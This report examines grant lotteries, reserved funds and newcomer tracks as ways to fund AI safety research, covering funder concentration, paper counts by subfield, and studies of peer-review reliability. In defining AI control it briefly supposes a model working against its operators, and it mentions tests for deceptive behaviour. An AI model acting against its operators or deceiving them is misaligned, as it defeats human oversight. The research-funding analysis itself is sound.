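# Lotteries, reserved funds and newcomer tracks for AI safety research

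## What are grant lotteries, reserved funds and newcomer tracks?

Research funders receive far more good proposals than they can pay for. Most ask experts to rank the proposals, then fund from the top of the list until the money runs out. A few instead hold lotteries among the proposals that experts consider good enough. Others reserve money for certain applicants, usually people early in their careers, or run separate tracks for people new to a field. These methods developed in general science funding. Whether they would also suit AI safety, the research that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, is a newer question. It is pressing because a handful of organisations supply much of that field's money.

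Public research funders receive more good applications than they can fund. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's largest public funder of research, assessed 28,866 applications for competitive grants in 2023-24 and funded 22% of them. *UK Research and Innovation* (2025), an inquiry by the National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog, describes UKRI's budget as "far too small" for all the high-quality proposals it receives. In the United States, *Research Funding*, by the microbiologists Fang and Casadevall (2016), cites a report on the National Science Foundation in which 68% of applications were rated meritorious but only a third of those were funded, so about 45 of every 100 applications were good enough but got no money.

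The complaint about how panels choose is harder to verify. UKRI's *Review of peer review* (2023), which the consultancy Technopolis carried out, lists known weaknesses of expert review, including two that bear on lotteries and reserves: panels tend to avoid risk and novelty, and they can favour established names and institutions. UKRI's official attitude to risk in research grants is "open" to "bold", the two most adventurous settings on a five-point scale, but when the National Audit Office surveyed 22 staff members with influence over funding decisions, 17 described the attitude in practice as "cautious" or "minimalist". The sample is tiny, and staff impressions are a weak substitute for measuring caution directly.

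### An ordinary grant round

Details differ between funders, but most rounds follow roughly the same path:

1. The funder publishes a call, which fixes the budget, the subject and who may apply.
2. Researchers write and submit proposals.
3. The funder's staff throw out applications that break the rules of the call.
4. Two or three outside experts read each remaining proposal, comment on it and score it.
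5. A panel of experts weighs those scores and ranks the proposals from best to worst.
6. The funder works down the ranking until the budget runs out.
7. Senior officials sign off the list, and the winners receive their awards.

The funding line is the point at which the money runs out. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, calls it the payline and expresses it as a percentile. Fang and Casadevall recount that when the NIH designed its system, the payline covered more than half of all applications. By 2016 it was around 10% in some NIH institutes, and the review procedure had barely changed.

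Individual reviewers have more power when fewer proposals are funded. When only one in ten succeeds, rather than half, a single poor score is often enough to sink a proposal, and a few reviewers can steer a whole field for as long as they serve. Fang and Casadevall argue that this pressure makes both applicants and reviewers more cautious. If so, scarcity causes some of the conservatism that critics complain about, and larger budgets would remove part of it.

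### Where each mechanism acts

In a partial lottery, reviewers screen the proposals, and a random draw then chooses among some or all of those that pass. Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues describe it in *Research funder's handbook* as a complement to peer review, and all known examples include some kind of screening. Some funders enter every proposal that passes into the draw. Others add a bypass, a rule that funds the top-rated proposals outright, and draw only among the others that pass. Either way, the panel no longer has to rank proposals of nearly equal merit.

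Because the draw comes after screening, it cannot help proposals that the screen rejected or people who never applied. *Assessment lotteries* (2026), a guide from CoARA, a coalition of organisations that want to reform research assessment, warns funders that a lottery does not fix a narrow applicant pool. The guide also describes a variant in which a draw at the start decides who may write a proposal, so people who lose the draw avoid the work of applying.

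A reserve, or set-aside, divides the budget before anyone reads a proposal. Suppose a funder with £10 million keeps £2 million for people within five years of their doctorate. Those people compete for that £2 million among themselves, and their cutoff for funding may be higher or lower than the general one, depending on how many of them apply. Quotas have a similar effect but are applied after proposals are ranked. The UKRI review describes funders that wait for the panel to finish its ranking, then check whether the list includes enough people from certain groups, such as first-time applicants. Neither method changes which ideas reviewers prefer, so an early-career researcher may well win reserved money for the obvious next step in a former supervisor's programme.

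A newcomer track is a separate route into funding, with its own rules, for people who have not received this kind of support before. The application form might be shorter, or might not ask for preliminary results that only an established laboratory could have. Many tracks also include training. In AI safety, the usual form is a fellowship of a few months that gives the newcomer a stipend, a mentor and a first project. Of the three mechanisms, a newcomer track is the most likely to change who applies, and it also gives the most influence to the people who select and supervise the fellows.

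Funders can combine these mechanisms. Fang and Casadevall, who want the NIH to adopt a lottery, suggest a second draw only for new investigators, with a more generous payline. This draw would be both a reserve and a partial lottery.

### The lottery idea before 2013

Several proposals to hand out research money by lot appeared in Britain in early 1998. In *Peer review*, a newspaper column of 6 February, the laser physicist Les Allen (1998) proposed that the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council replace its panels and referees with "a lottery for all the available funds". His reasons were personal, since six of his eight applications to the research councils between 1971 and 1982 had failed, and he had heard informally that one individual was largely responsible. When that person left the committee, a member of the council's staff telephoned to suggest that he apply again, and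 this time he succeeded. This is one disappointed applicant's account, with no reply from the other side, but it describes what advocates of lotteries fear most, a well-placed reviewer who can block a line of work for years.

A week later the sociologist Ann Oakley answered with a letter, *Let's have a grant lottery* (1998). Some years before, as a member of the grants board of the Economic and Social Research Council, she had proposed a more careful approach, in which the council would screen all proposals and randomly assign those that passed to either ordinary peer review or a lottery. It would then compare the two groups on whether projects finished, how assessors graded the final reports and what the researchers published. Her colleagues met the idea with "a stunned silence". The design was good because it would have measured any loss of quality from using a lottery. Twenty-eight years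 later, CoARA still describes the effects of lotteries as largely unknown.

Histories of grant lotteries usually begin with *Chance and grants*, a one-page article by the American journalist Daniel Greenberg in *The Lancet* of 28 February 1998. Greenberg argued that luck already decides most grant competitions, so an open lottery would work as well and cost less.

The same year, Gerald Goodhardt proposed the version closest to what funders later adopted, in a comment for a statistics journal, reprinted in Equality by Lot's blog post *Research* (2011). He noted that in 1995 the Economic and Social Research Council gave its highest grade to 522 applications but had money for only 225. He believed that its committees chose among the 522 largely by looking at who had completed past projects. He thought this was a reasonable way to reduce risk, but that it tended to create "a limited circle of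 researchers" and discourage everyone else. He suggested awarding about 80% of the money as before and drawing lots for the rest among the top-graded proposals still unfunded, which would now be called a partial lottery with a bypass. If all grants had been the same size, the committees would have picked 180 winners and another 45 would have been drawn from the remaining 342, giving each a chance of about one in eight.

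Little came of this for over a decade. Avin (2018), in *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds*, traces the proposals that followed, including a 2007 model by Brezis and a 2011 study by Graves and colleagues of how much reviewers' scores varied in Australia. The 2011 study suggested that panels fund some proposals outright, reject others outright and draw lots among those that are hard to tell apart. Also in 2011, Conall Boyle, who collects records of real lotteries for scarce goods, wrote on Equality by Lot that he came across the idea of lotteries for research funding "usually as a sort of joke" and knew of no funder that had tried it.

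The Health Research Council of New Zealand (HRC) was the first public funder to award grants by lottery, with its Explorer Grants in 2013. According to an article in the NZ Herald, highly innovative applications had repeatedly missed the council's funding line because reviewers found them too risky or unconventional, and the council wanted a scheme that worked differently. Applicants wrote a short proposal, which assessors read without seeing the applicant's name. The assessors judged only whether the idea was viable and could transform its field, without ranking the proposals. The council then used random numbers from a spreadsheet to choose which qualifying proposals to fund.

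The first call offered three awards and drew 116 applications. HRC's *New Explorer Grants prove popular* attributes the interest to less well-established researchers, who thought "blind" assessment would help them against better-known rivals. By the funder's own account, then, anonymity attracted applicants more than the draw did. The scheme introduced both at once, along with the short form, so it is hard to attribute any later result to the lottery alone. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports that assessors rejected 99 applications in that first round and that three of the remaining 17 won the draw. The two stages were almost equally selective, since an application had about a one in seven chance of passing assessment and then about a one in six chance of winning the draw.

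### AI safety research and what it competes for

AI safety research covers technical work on making AI systems do what people intend, and on limiting the damage when they do not. It is divided into research agendas, which are lines of work that share aims and methods. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained model computes. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways for people to check the work of systems that outperform them. AI control researchers assume that a model might be working against its operators, and design safeguards that hold anyway. Evaluations researchers build tests for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour. Agent foundations is closer to mathematics and philosophy. Its researchers study what it means for an idealised reasoner to have goals and beliefs and to act on them, often without running any model.

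People in these agendas compete for grants, training places and computing time. Grants pay salaries and running costs, and training places give newcomers a mentor and a way into the field. Computing time, which researchers measure in GPU hours (one hour on one of the processors used to train and run AI models), limits which experiments they can run. The agendas need these resources in very different proportions. An interpretability team can do little without processors, while somebody working on agent foundations may need little more than a salary. A funder could therefore spread its grants evenly across agendas and still leave the field unbalanced if most of the mentors or processors served one agenda.

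Funder concentration is the degree to which a field's money comes from a few funders, and agenda concentration is the degree to which its resources go to a few research agendas. Both can be measured by the effective number, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. This is the number of equal-sized funders or agendas that would give the same concentration.

The effective number of funders can differ widely from the effective number of agendas. In one invented field, ten funders of equal size each put 80% of their money into interpretability and 5% into each of four other agendas. The effective number of funders is 10, and the effective number of agendas is about 1.5. In another invented field, one funder supplies 90% of the money and ten small ones supply 1% each, and all of them divide their money equally among eight agendas. The effective number of funders is about 1.2, and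 the effective number of agendas is 8. The first pattern could arise if the funders took advice from the same few people, or if nearly everyone who applied worked on interpretability. The second requires only that the dominant funder choose to support a variety of agendas.

So fixing one problem may not fix the other. A lottery inside the dominant funder might change the mix of agendas, but it would not add any funders. New donors who follow the old donors' advisers would increase the number of funders but support the same agendas. Funder concentration is also dangerous whatever the mix of agendas. Fang and Casadevall point out that a rejected paper usually finds another journal, whereas a scientist whom the NIH turns down has little or no alternative, and the work does not happen. The same would be true in any field with one main source of money.

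For an AI safety funder, the case for lotteries, reserved funds and newcomer tracks depends on whether they widen the range of people and ideas that get support, and on how much they reduce selection quality. Selection quality here means the value of the work they choose compared with what another rule would have chosen. It is hard to measure even in principle because, as the National Audit Office observes of research in general, transformative impact usually comes from a small group of highly successful outliers. A scheme could fund many more failures than a panel would and still do better overall because it funded one outlier, or fund a respectable set of projects and do much worse because it missed one. A trial with a few dozen grants would probably not detect the difference.

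## How concentrated are money and topics in AI safety?

One funder gives more money to AI safety than all the others combined on the best current list, which is in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund runs a website where people post funding proposals in public, and is itself one of the smaller funders on the list. The table below shows the list's figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars, and each funder's share of the total.

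| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
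| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | – | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
| Total | 566.2 | | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants from Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, from Moskovitz as well.

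### The effective number of funders

The effective number of funders for 2025 is one divided by the sum of the squared shares in the table. Coefficient Giving's share of 0.722 adds 0.522 to that sum, and Longview's 0.106 adds 0.011. The Survival and Flourishing Fund adds about 0.004, Macroscopic about 0.003, and the remaining four funders about 0.001 combined. The sum is 0.541, which gives an effective number of about 1.85.

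For 2026, Coefficient Giving contributes 0.292, the OpenAI Foundation 0.018, Longview 0.012 and everyone else about 0.008. These add up to 0.330, which gives an effective number of about 3.03 funders. The money was therefore about as concentrated in 2026 as if three equal funders had supplied all of it, compared with two in 2025.

The effective number depends mostly on the largest share. When one funder gives 72% of the money, the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.522, or about 1.9, even if a thousand donors split the other 28%. It can rise much only if the largest share falls, so the arrival of other large funders affects it more than the number of small ones. Manifund expects Coefficient Giving to more than double its giving, but Coefficient Giving's share is falling because the rest of the list is growing faster, from $157 million to $852 million.

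### Faults in the funder figures

The 2026 column contains forecasts, and the largest are among the least certain. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for all catastrophic risks, not only AI. If AI received $700 million of it, the effective number would be 3.9. The OpenAI Foundation announced in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes defences against biological and cyber threats. By 1 November it had not published a list of those grants. Replacing Manifund's $250 million with $130 million lowers the effective number to 2.8. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down. An effective number from about 2.5 to 4 would be defensible for 2026.

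The 2025 figure is more robust. Manifund adds up two of Coefficient Giving's public grant lists, $324.3 million from its AI fund and $85.0 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks more broadly. Some of the second sum probably went to other risks, but the public lists are also incomplete. They omit a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, announced in July 2026. Using Coefficient Giving's own 2025 figure of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building would make the effective number 2.0. The Astralis Foundation has no figure for 2025, but it reported giving out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Counting all of that in 2025 also gives 2.0.

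Some money appears twice, because Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, which makes its own grants, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. These sums are too small to matter much. But Moskovitz, who with Tuna is Coefficient Giving's main donor, is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. He also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform that pools donors' money. If the table grouped money by who owns it, his and Tuna's share would be about 56% and the effective number about 2.9. This would also split up Longview and Astralis, which both move money for many donors, so a full count by owner might come out higher or lower.

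The table's omissions are harder to fix. It has no rows for governments and leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety researchers. That spending could be very large, and a grant table cannot show how it is divided among research agendas.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of events in the field from 2005 to mid-2026, includes government funders. It lists $763.6 million in grants from 20 funders, led by Open Philanthropy ($177 million), the UK's AI Security Institute ($159 million) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($144 million). The 20 funders' totals give an effective number of funders of 6.7, more than twice the figure from Manifund's forecasts.

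Most of that gap comes from missing grants. The dataset has only 79 grant entries, and the $177 million it records for Open Philanthropy over more than a decade is less than half of what Manifund found in that funder's public lists for 2025 alone. Several of the government entries are also announced budgets for whole programmes rather than grants paid out. Still, governments have become important, as the dataset shows. It lists the UK institute's budget as about £50 million a year, and treating all of that as grants would raise Manifund's 2025 figure from 1.85 to about 2.2.

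### What safety papers are about

There is no comparable table for topics, so people usually count papers instead. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, sorted 69,290 papers that ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. The paper is mainly about how little safety research deals with harm to Black communities, but it also tracks the mix of safety subfields over time. The shares below are Silva's, and the paper counts are calculated from them.

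| Group of subfields | Share in 2020 | Share in 2025 | Papers in 2020 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 32.5% | 19 | about 417 |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% | 60% | 6 | about 770 |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 0.6% | 6 | about 8 |
| All safety papers | | | 34 | 1,282 |

Most of the work in the middle row consists of attacking or constraining models. It includes red-teaming, in which researchers try to provoke bad behaviour, and training methods meant to make models behave well.

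Silva writes that agent foundations "almost disappeared", which is true of its share of papers, but the number of papers hardly changed. Interpretability lost two-fifths of its share even though the number of papers on it grew about 22-fold. An agenda can therefore lose share without losing any researchers, and a funder worried about agent foundations should probably ask why it didn't grow with the rest of the field.

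The 2020 figures are based on only 34 papers, so one paper changes a share by about three percentage points. Silva marks shares as unstable for any year with fewer than 50 papers. The samples stayed small through 2023, with 126 papers in 2021 and 2022 combined and 160 in 2023, then rose to 580 in 2024.

#### How the papers were sorted

A language model sorted every paper by title and abstract into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It was instructed to keep doubtful cases, and it classed 3,172 papers as safety. Using a longer prompt, the model then rated how central safety was to each of these papers, from one to three, and assigned each a subfield. Removing the papers that treated safety as a side note left 2,182.

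As a check, Silva ran samples through a model from another family. The two models agreed on the group of subfields for 85% of papers, well above chance. They also agreed 85% of the time on whether safety was central enough to a paper, but most papers pass that test, so chance would produce much of the agreement. One of the paper's authors read the titles and abstracts behind 131 disagreements and sided with the original labels in 73% of them. This check cannot catch papers that both models got wrong.

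The definition of safety matters more than these errors. Silva compared the results with an earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller, who used a broader definition. Silva's first model classified 1,882 of the papers that they had called safety, and it put only 27% of them in the safety class. It put most of the others under reliability or general machine learning.

One of the rules also affects the trend. Silva counts work on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) as safety if it concerns language models or AI agents, but as reliability if it concerns narrow vision models. Much of the robustness research of 2020 was about image classifiers, so the rule leaves it out. When researchers moved to chatbots, similar work began to count as safety. Interpretability work counted throughout, even on toy models. Some of the swing away from interpretability may therefore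 come from the rule rather than a change in what researchers wanted to study.

#### A second count of papers

Another language-model count covers only three of the ten conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, but runs from 2019 to 2026. It found 2,328 safety papers among 55,794, and safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. The two counts show similar overall growth, with safety making up 6.4% of accepted papers in 2025 in Silva and 6.1% in the three-conference count. Interpretability is the largest subfield over the whole period in both counts.

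They differ on how interpretability got there. In Silva's data, its share starts above half and falls. In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which searched preprints by keyword, suggests a third pattern. It found 69 interpretability papers in 2021 and 657 in 2025, while a separate search for all safety papers found 351 and 3,813. That puts interpretability's share at about 20% in 2021 and 17% in 2025, which is close to flat, but these figures are rough because the two searches used different terms. Interpretability seems to have grown enormously in absolute terms, but it is unclear whether its share fell.

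The effective number can also summarise topics, but it is less reliable there because it depends on how the field is divided. Silva's 19 subfields have an effective number of 4.9 over the six years, and the 17 subfields in the three-conference count have one of 6.1. Merging Silva's subfields into seven broad groups lowers their effective number from 4.9 to 4.1. *Methodology*, the notes to a yearly review of technical safety work, explains why no division is natural. The review sorts the field into about 70 agendas, each of which may be united by a method, an aim or just a set of people who work together. Some agendas are tightly organised, but one of the biggest, the routine work of making each new model behave better, has no leader, and the people doing it hardly think of it as an agenda.

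Comparisons over time are slightly more meaningful within one classification. In 2020 a single group accounted for 56% of Silva's safety papers, so the effective number of groups that year was at most 3.2. The figure for the whole period is 4.1, and it comes mostly from papers published in 2024 and 2025. If anything, conference papers on safety have become more evenly spread across groups, even though agent foundations has become a tiny part of them.

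Conference papers are also an unrepresentative sample of the field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, point out that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to AI safety, and that researchers often release new work as preprints and blog posts. They therefore added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to their collection of safety papers. The counts will understate the size of agendas whose researchers seldom submit to conferences.

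### Where the people work

Counting people avoids some of this. A 2025 headcount found about 620 full-time-equivalent staff at active technical AI safety organisations and about 490 at organisations working on policy, advocacy and other non-technical matters. The same person's estimates three years earlier were 300 and 100.

The headcount has its own problems. Each organisation gets a single category, so all 40 people at Anthropic appear under interpretability, and about a third of the total falls under "miscellaneous". The list includes Apart Research twice and misses many academics and Chinese groups. It gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 people, but a member of the centre put the number at about 18.

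Even so, the differences in how people, papers and money are spread are too large for these faults to explain fully. The last column below uses the grants in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*.

| Topic | Papers at ten conferences, 2020–25 | Papers at three conferences, 2019–26 | Staff in 2025 | Recorded grants, 2005–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 (35%) | 657 (28%) | about 122 (20%) | $1.04 million |
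| Evaluations | 11 (0.5%) | 55 (2.4%) | about 100 (16%) | $96.7 million |
| AI control | 2 (0.1%) | 9 (0.4%) | 11 (2%) | at least $32 million |
| Agent foundations | 37 (1.7%) | 27 (1.2%) | 8 (1%) | no figure |

The paper counts for evaluations cover only tests for dangerous capabilities. Adding Silva's papers on other harm evaluations and on auditing brings the total to 115, or about 5%, still far below the share of staff who work on evaluations. All evaluation staff work at three organisations, the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, which probably publish much of their work as reports. Agent foundations is small on every measure with a figure. Its oldest organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024, which leaves only eight people at three small groups in the headcount.

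Safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 in 2022 to 744 in 2025, about 15 times as many, while technical staff roughly doubled. Most of the new papers must therefore come from people outside the specialist organisations, and affiliations and acknowledgements support this. Only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with available full text had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. Among the 2026 papers, 150 of 954 had such a link. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the next most often named philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10.

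Comparing the funder table with the paper counts supports only limited conclusions, because the funders in the table pay for a minority of the papers. A change in the mix of papers may therefore have little to do with what those funders chose. The growth in papers on attacks and defences, for example, could easily have come from university researchers who began studying chatbots because so many others had.

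### Money by research agenda

There does not seem to be a dataset that assigns every grant from every funder to a research agenda, so it is hard to tell whether concentrated funding narrows the range of topics.

The widest database of grants is Trace, which Manifund launched in August 2026. It covers $3.5 billion in more than 4,900 grants, sorted by cause area. Manifund warns that AI did most of the tagging and may have made mistakes. Trace also relies on guesses for funders that do not report their giving. The funders' own records are no more detailed. The grant list on Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* page gave the same broad label to $615,000 for cryptographic methods of auditing AI systems and to nearly $3 million in general support for a governance institute. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* covers the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended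 for funding that year, and puts 86% of the money under AI with no further breakdown. The yearly review that *Methodology* describes lists about 70 agendas but gives no funding figures.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* comes closest to a breakdown of funding by topic, since it assigns most of its 79 grant entries to a research direction. The largest is field-building at $326.1 million, which includes money for the UK's AI Security Institute. Another $83.6 million has no specific direction. The total for interpretability is $1.04 million, which excludes $50 million invested in Goodfire, an interpretability company, because the dataset keeps investments separate from grants.

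Its evaluations figure is also incomplete. The dataset records one evaluations grant from Open Philanthropy, worth $1.5 million. A hand count of that funder's 2024 grants found $28 million for technical AI safety, of which 68%, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. The hand count shows that sorting grants by agenda is feasible for one funder with public records. General support would be hard to classify even if every funder published its grants, because an organisation can divide that money among several agendas and change the split after receiving it.

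## How well can reviewers tell good proposals apart?

Reviewers may disagree, so that an applicant's chances depend on who reads the proposal, or they may agree and be wrong about which projects will turn out well. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the example of two committees that choose papers by counting their references, and so would make the same bad choices. Agreement is easier to study because researchers need only the scores. To study how well reviewers predict success, they have to wait years for results and then decide which results count as good.

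### How much reviewers agree

Most studies of reviewer agreement estimate reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals rather than between reviewers. A reliability of 1 means that all reviewers of a proposal give it the same score, while 0 means that two scores for the same proposal are no more alike than scores for two different proposals.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging reviews raises reliability because some of the reviewers' differences cancel out. If one review has reliability r, the average of n reviews has reliability nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). With three to five reviews per application, the reliability of the Norwegian averages was 0.50 to 0.65. Reaching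 0.75, a common benchmark for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

Reviewers mostly disagreed about particular applications. Very little of the disagreement came from some reviewers being stricter than others, so correcting for strictness would hardly reduce it. Subject specialists disagreed with each other about 15% more than other reviewers did, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

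*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) found that reviewers for this European Union grant programme agreed closely. But it measured how close their scores were to each other, which is different from reliability. Reviewers' scores were closer together at the Foundation Dam than at the other three Norwegian funders, yet its reliability was the lowest of the four because its applications all scored within such a narrow band that even small disagreements could reorder them.

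#### How many decisions would change

*Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (Graves, Barnett and Clarke, 2011) estimated how many applicants to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council would have won or lost with other reviewers, which reliability doesn't show. In 2009 the council's 45 panels, each with 7 to 13 members, scored 2,705 applications and funded 620. To imitate a slightly different panel, Graves and colleagues drew scores for each application at random from those the panel members had given, with repeats allowed. They then ranked the applications again, and repeated the process to see how far each one moved.

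| Result across the simulated panels | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Always funded | 255 | 9% |
| Sometimes funded | 788 | 29% |
| Never funded | 1,662 | 61% |

Of the 620 applications that won money, 59% were only "sometimes funded" in the simulation, meaning that they fell below the funding line in at least one simulated draw. Some of them may have won almost every time, so the 59% is not a winner's chance of losing. However, the simulation only reshuffled scores from members of the same panel, and Graves and colleagues expected two independent panels to differ more.

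#### A study that found no agreement

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) report the most pessimistic result in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications in a replica of the NIH review process and estimated a reliability of zero. They concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the research.

However, all 25 applications had won NIH funding, either at the first attempt or after revision. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) explain that reliability depends on differences between proposals, so it falls when all the proposals are good, however careful the reviewers are. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications covering the full range of quality, they found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only the best-scored applications,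 roughly 70% of the sample, the estimate dropped to about zero.

That drop is partly an artefact. Erosheva and colleagues chose the best applications using the same scores whose reliability they were measuring, which makes the average scores of the chosen applications artificially similar. This problem doesn't affect Pier and colleagues' result, because their 25 applications had already been through a separate review. Their result is therefore good evidence that reviewers struggle to rank strong applications against each other, but it can't show that peer review is arbitrary across the whole range of applications.

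Panels usually discuss proposals before they settle on scores. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. A funder that sees only one panel could easily mistake its members' agreement for accuracy.

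#### Running the whole review twice

The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second, from 2021.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
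| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if both chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 49% | 50.6% |

If the conference had used different reviewers, about half of its accepted papers would have been different. The 2021 disagreement rate is also slightly too low, because it counts 118 papers as agreements even though their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764, or 26.6%.

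Much of this disagreement was mild. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of the disputed papers what had happened, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. Disagreement doesn't seem to have increased since. Using public scores from ICLR, another machine learning conference, *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimated that two committees would have disagreed 20–25% of the time between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. However, the method underestimated disagreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment.

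Of the available evidence, these experiments are the closest to AI safety, but they are about finished papers. Grant reviewers have to judge work that hasn't been done yet, which is presumably harder.

### Whether scores predict results

Predictive validity is how closely the scores given at application match later results. Lauer and colleagues (2015) found hardly any in 6,873 grants that the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute had funded over thirty years. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026), which reviews this literature, says the study tested whether panel rankings separated grants that led to a paper in the most-cited tenth from grants that did not. The area under the curve, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups, was 0.52. This means that if someone picked one grant of each kind at random, the more successful grant would have had the better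 ranking 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Li and Agha (2015, reproduced by Science in the Classroom as *Does peer review choose the best science?*) reached a much more favourable conclusion. They studied 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, comparing grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year. After adjusting for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution, they found that a score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, went with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications, 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%. Reviewers were therefore apparently learning something from the proposals that they could not have got from a CV.

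Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that Li and Agha had included many grants whose scores would be too poor to win funding today. They reanalysed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 grants in the top 20 percentiles. Among these grants, the area under the curve was 0.54, and the ranking explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. Of the grants with the best possible percentile score, 17% produced no citations.

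The two analyses are compatible. The average grant in Li and Agha's sample received 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 44 citations. The standard deviation was 574, so a gap of 44 would be too small to notice when comparing any two grants. Scores can therefore predict one grant's results poorly, while choosing by them still raises the average over thousands of grants. A small funder that followed the scores could expect the same percentage gain but would probably never be able to detect it in its own results.

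Citations are also a questionable measure of value. If reviewers like fashionable topics and later researchers cite fashionable papers, review scores will predict citations even when the panel has overlooked something important. This makes citations a poor way to test whether panels neglect unusual research agendas.

### Why studies of funded grants understate prediction

All three studies cover only funded grants, because a rejected project usually produces nothing to count. They therefore can't compare the proposals a panel funded with those it turned down, where the panel's judgment is likely to be most accurate. Statisticians call this range restriction. In the invented example below, a panel ranks eight proposals and funds the top four. The table shows the value each proposal would have produced with funding.

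| Panel's rank | Value if funded | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Funded |
| 2 | 9 | Funded |
| 3 | 5 | Funded |
| 4 | 8 | Funded |
| 5 | 6 | Rejected |
| 6 | 4 | Rejected |
| 7 | 1 | Rejected |
| 8 | 3 | Rejected |

Among the four funded proposals, the better-ranked proposal was more valuable in three of the six pairs, so the ranking looks no better than chance to a researcher who sees only these four. Among all eight proposals, the better-ranked one was more valuable in 23 of the 28 pairs, or 82%. The panel did well, since the funded proposals have an average value of 7.25 and the rejected ones 3.5, but the researcher can't see this without data on the rejected proposals.

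Range restriction seems to explain only part of the weak prediction in real grants, so scores probably predict results better than these studies show, but still not well. Suppose scores and results both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5 across all applicants. Among the top fifth by score, the correlation would be only about 0.26. In Fang, Bowen and Casadevall's data, the correlation between scores and citations was about 0.09, which would correspond to roughly 0.19 across all applicants by the same calculation in reverse. This estimate is crude, because a few grants receive a huge share of citations and nobody knows how the rejected projects would have done.

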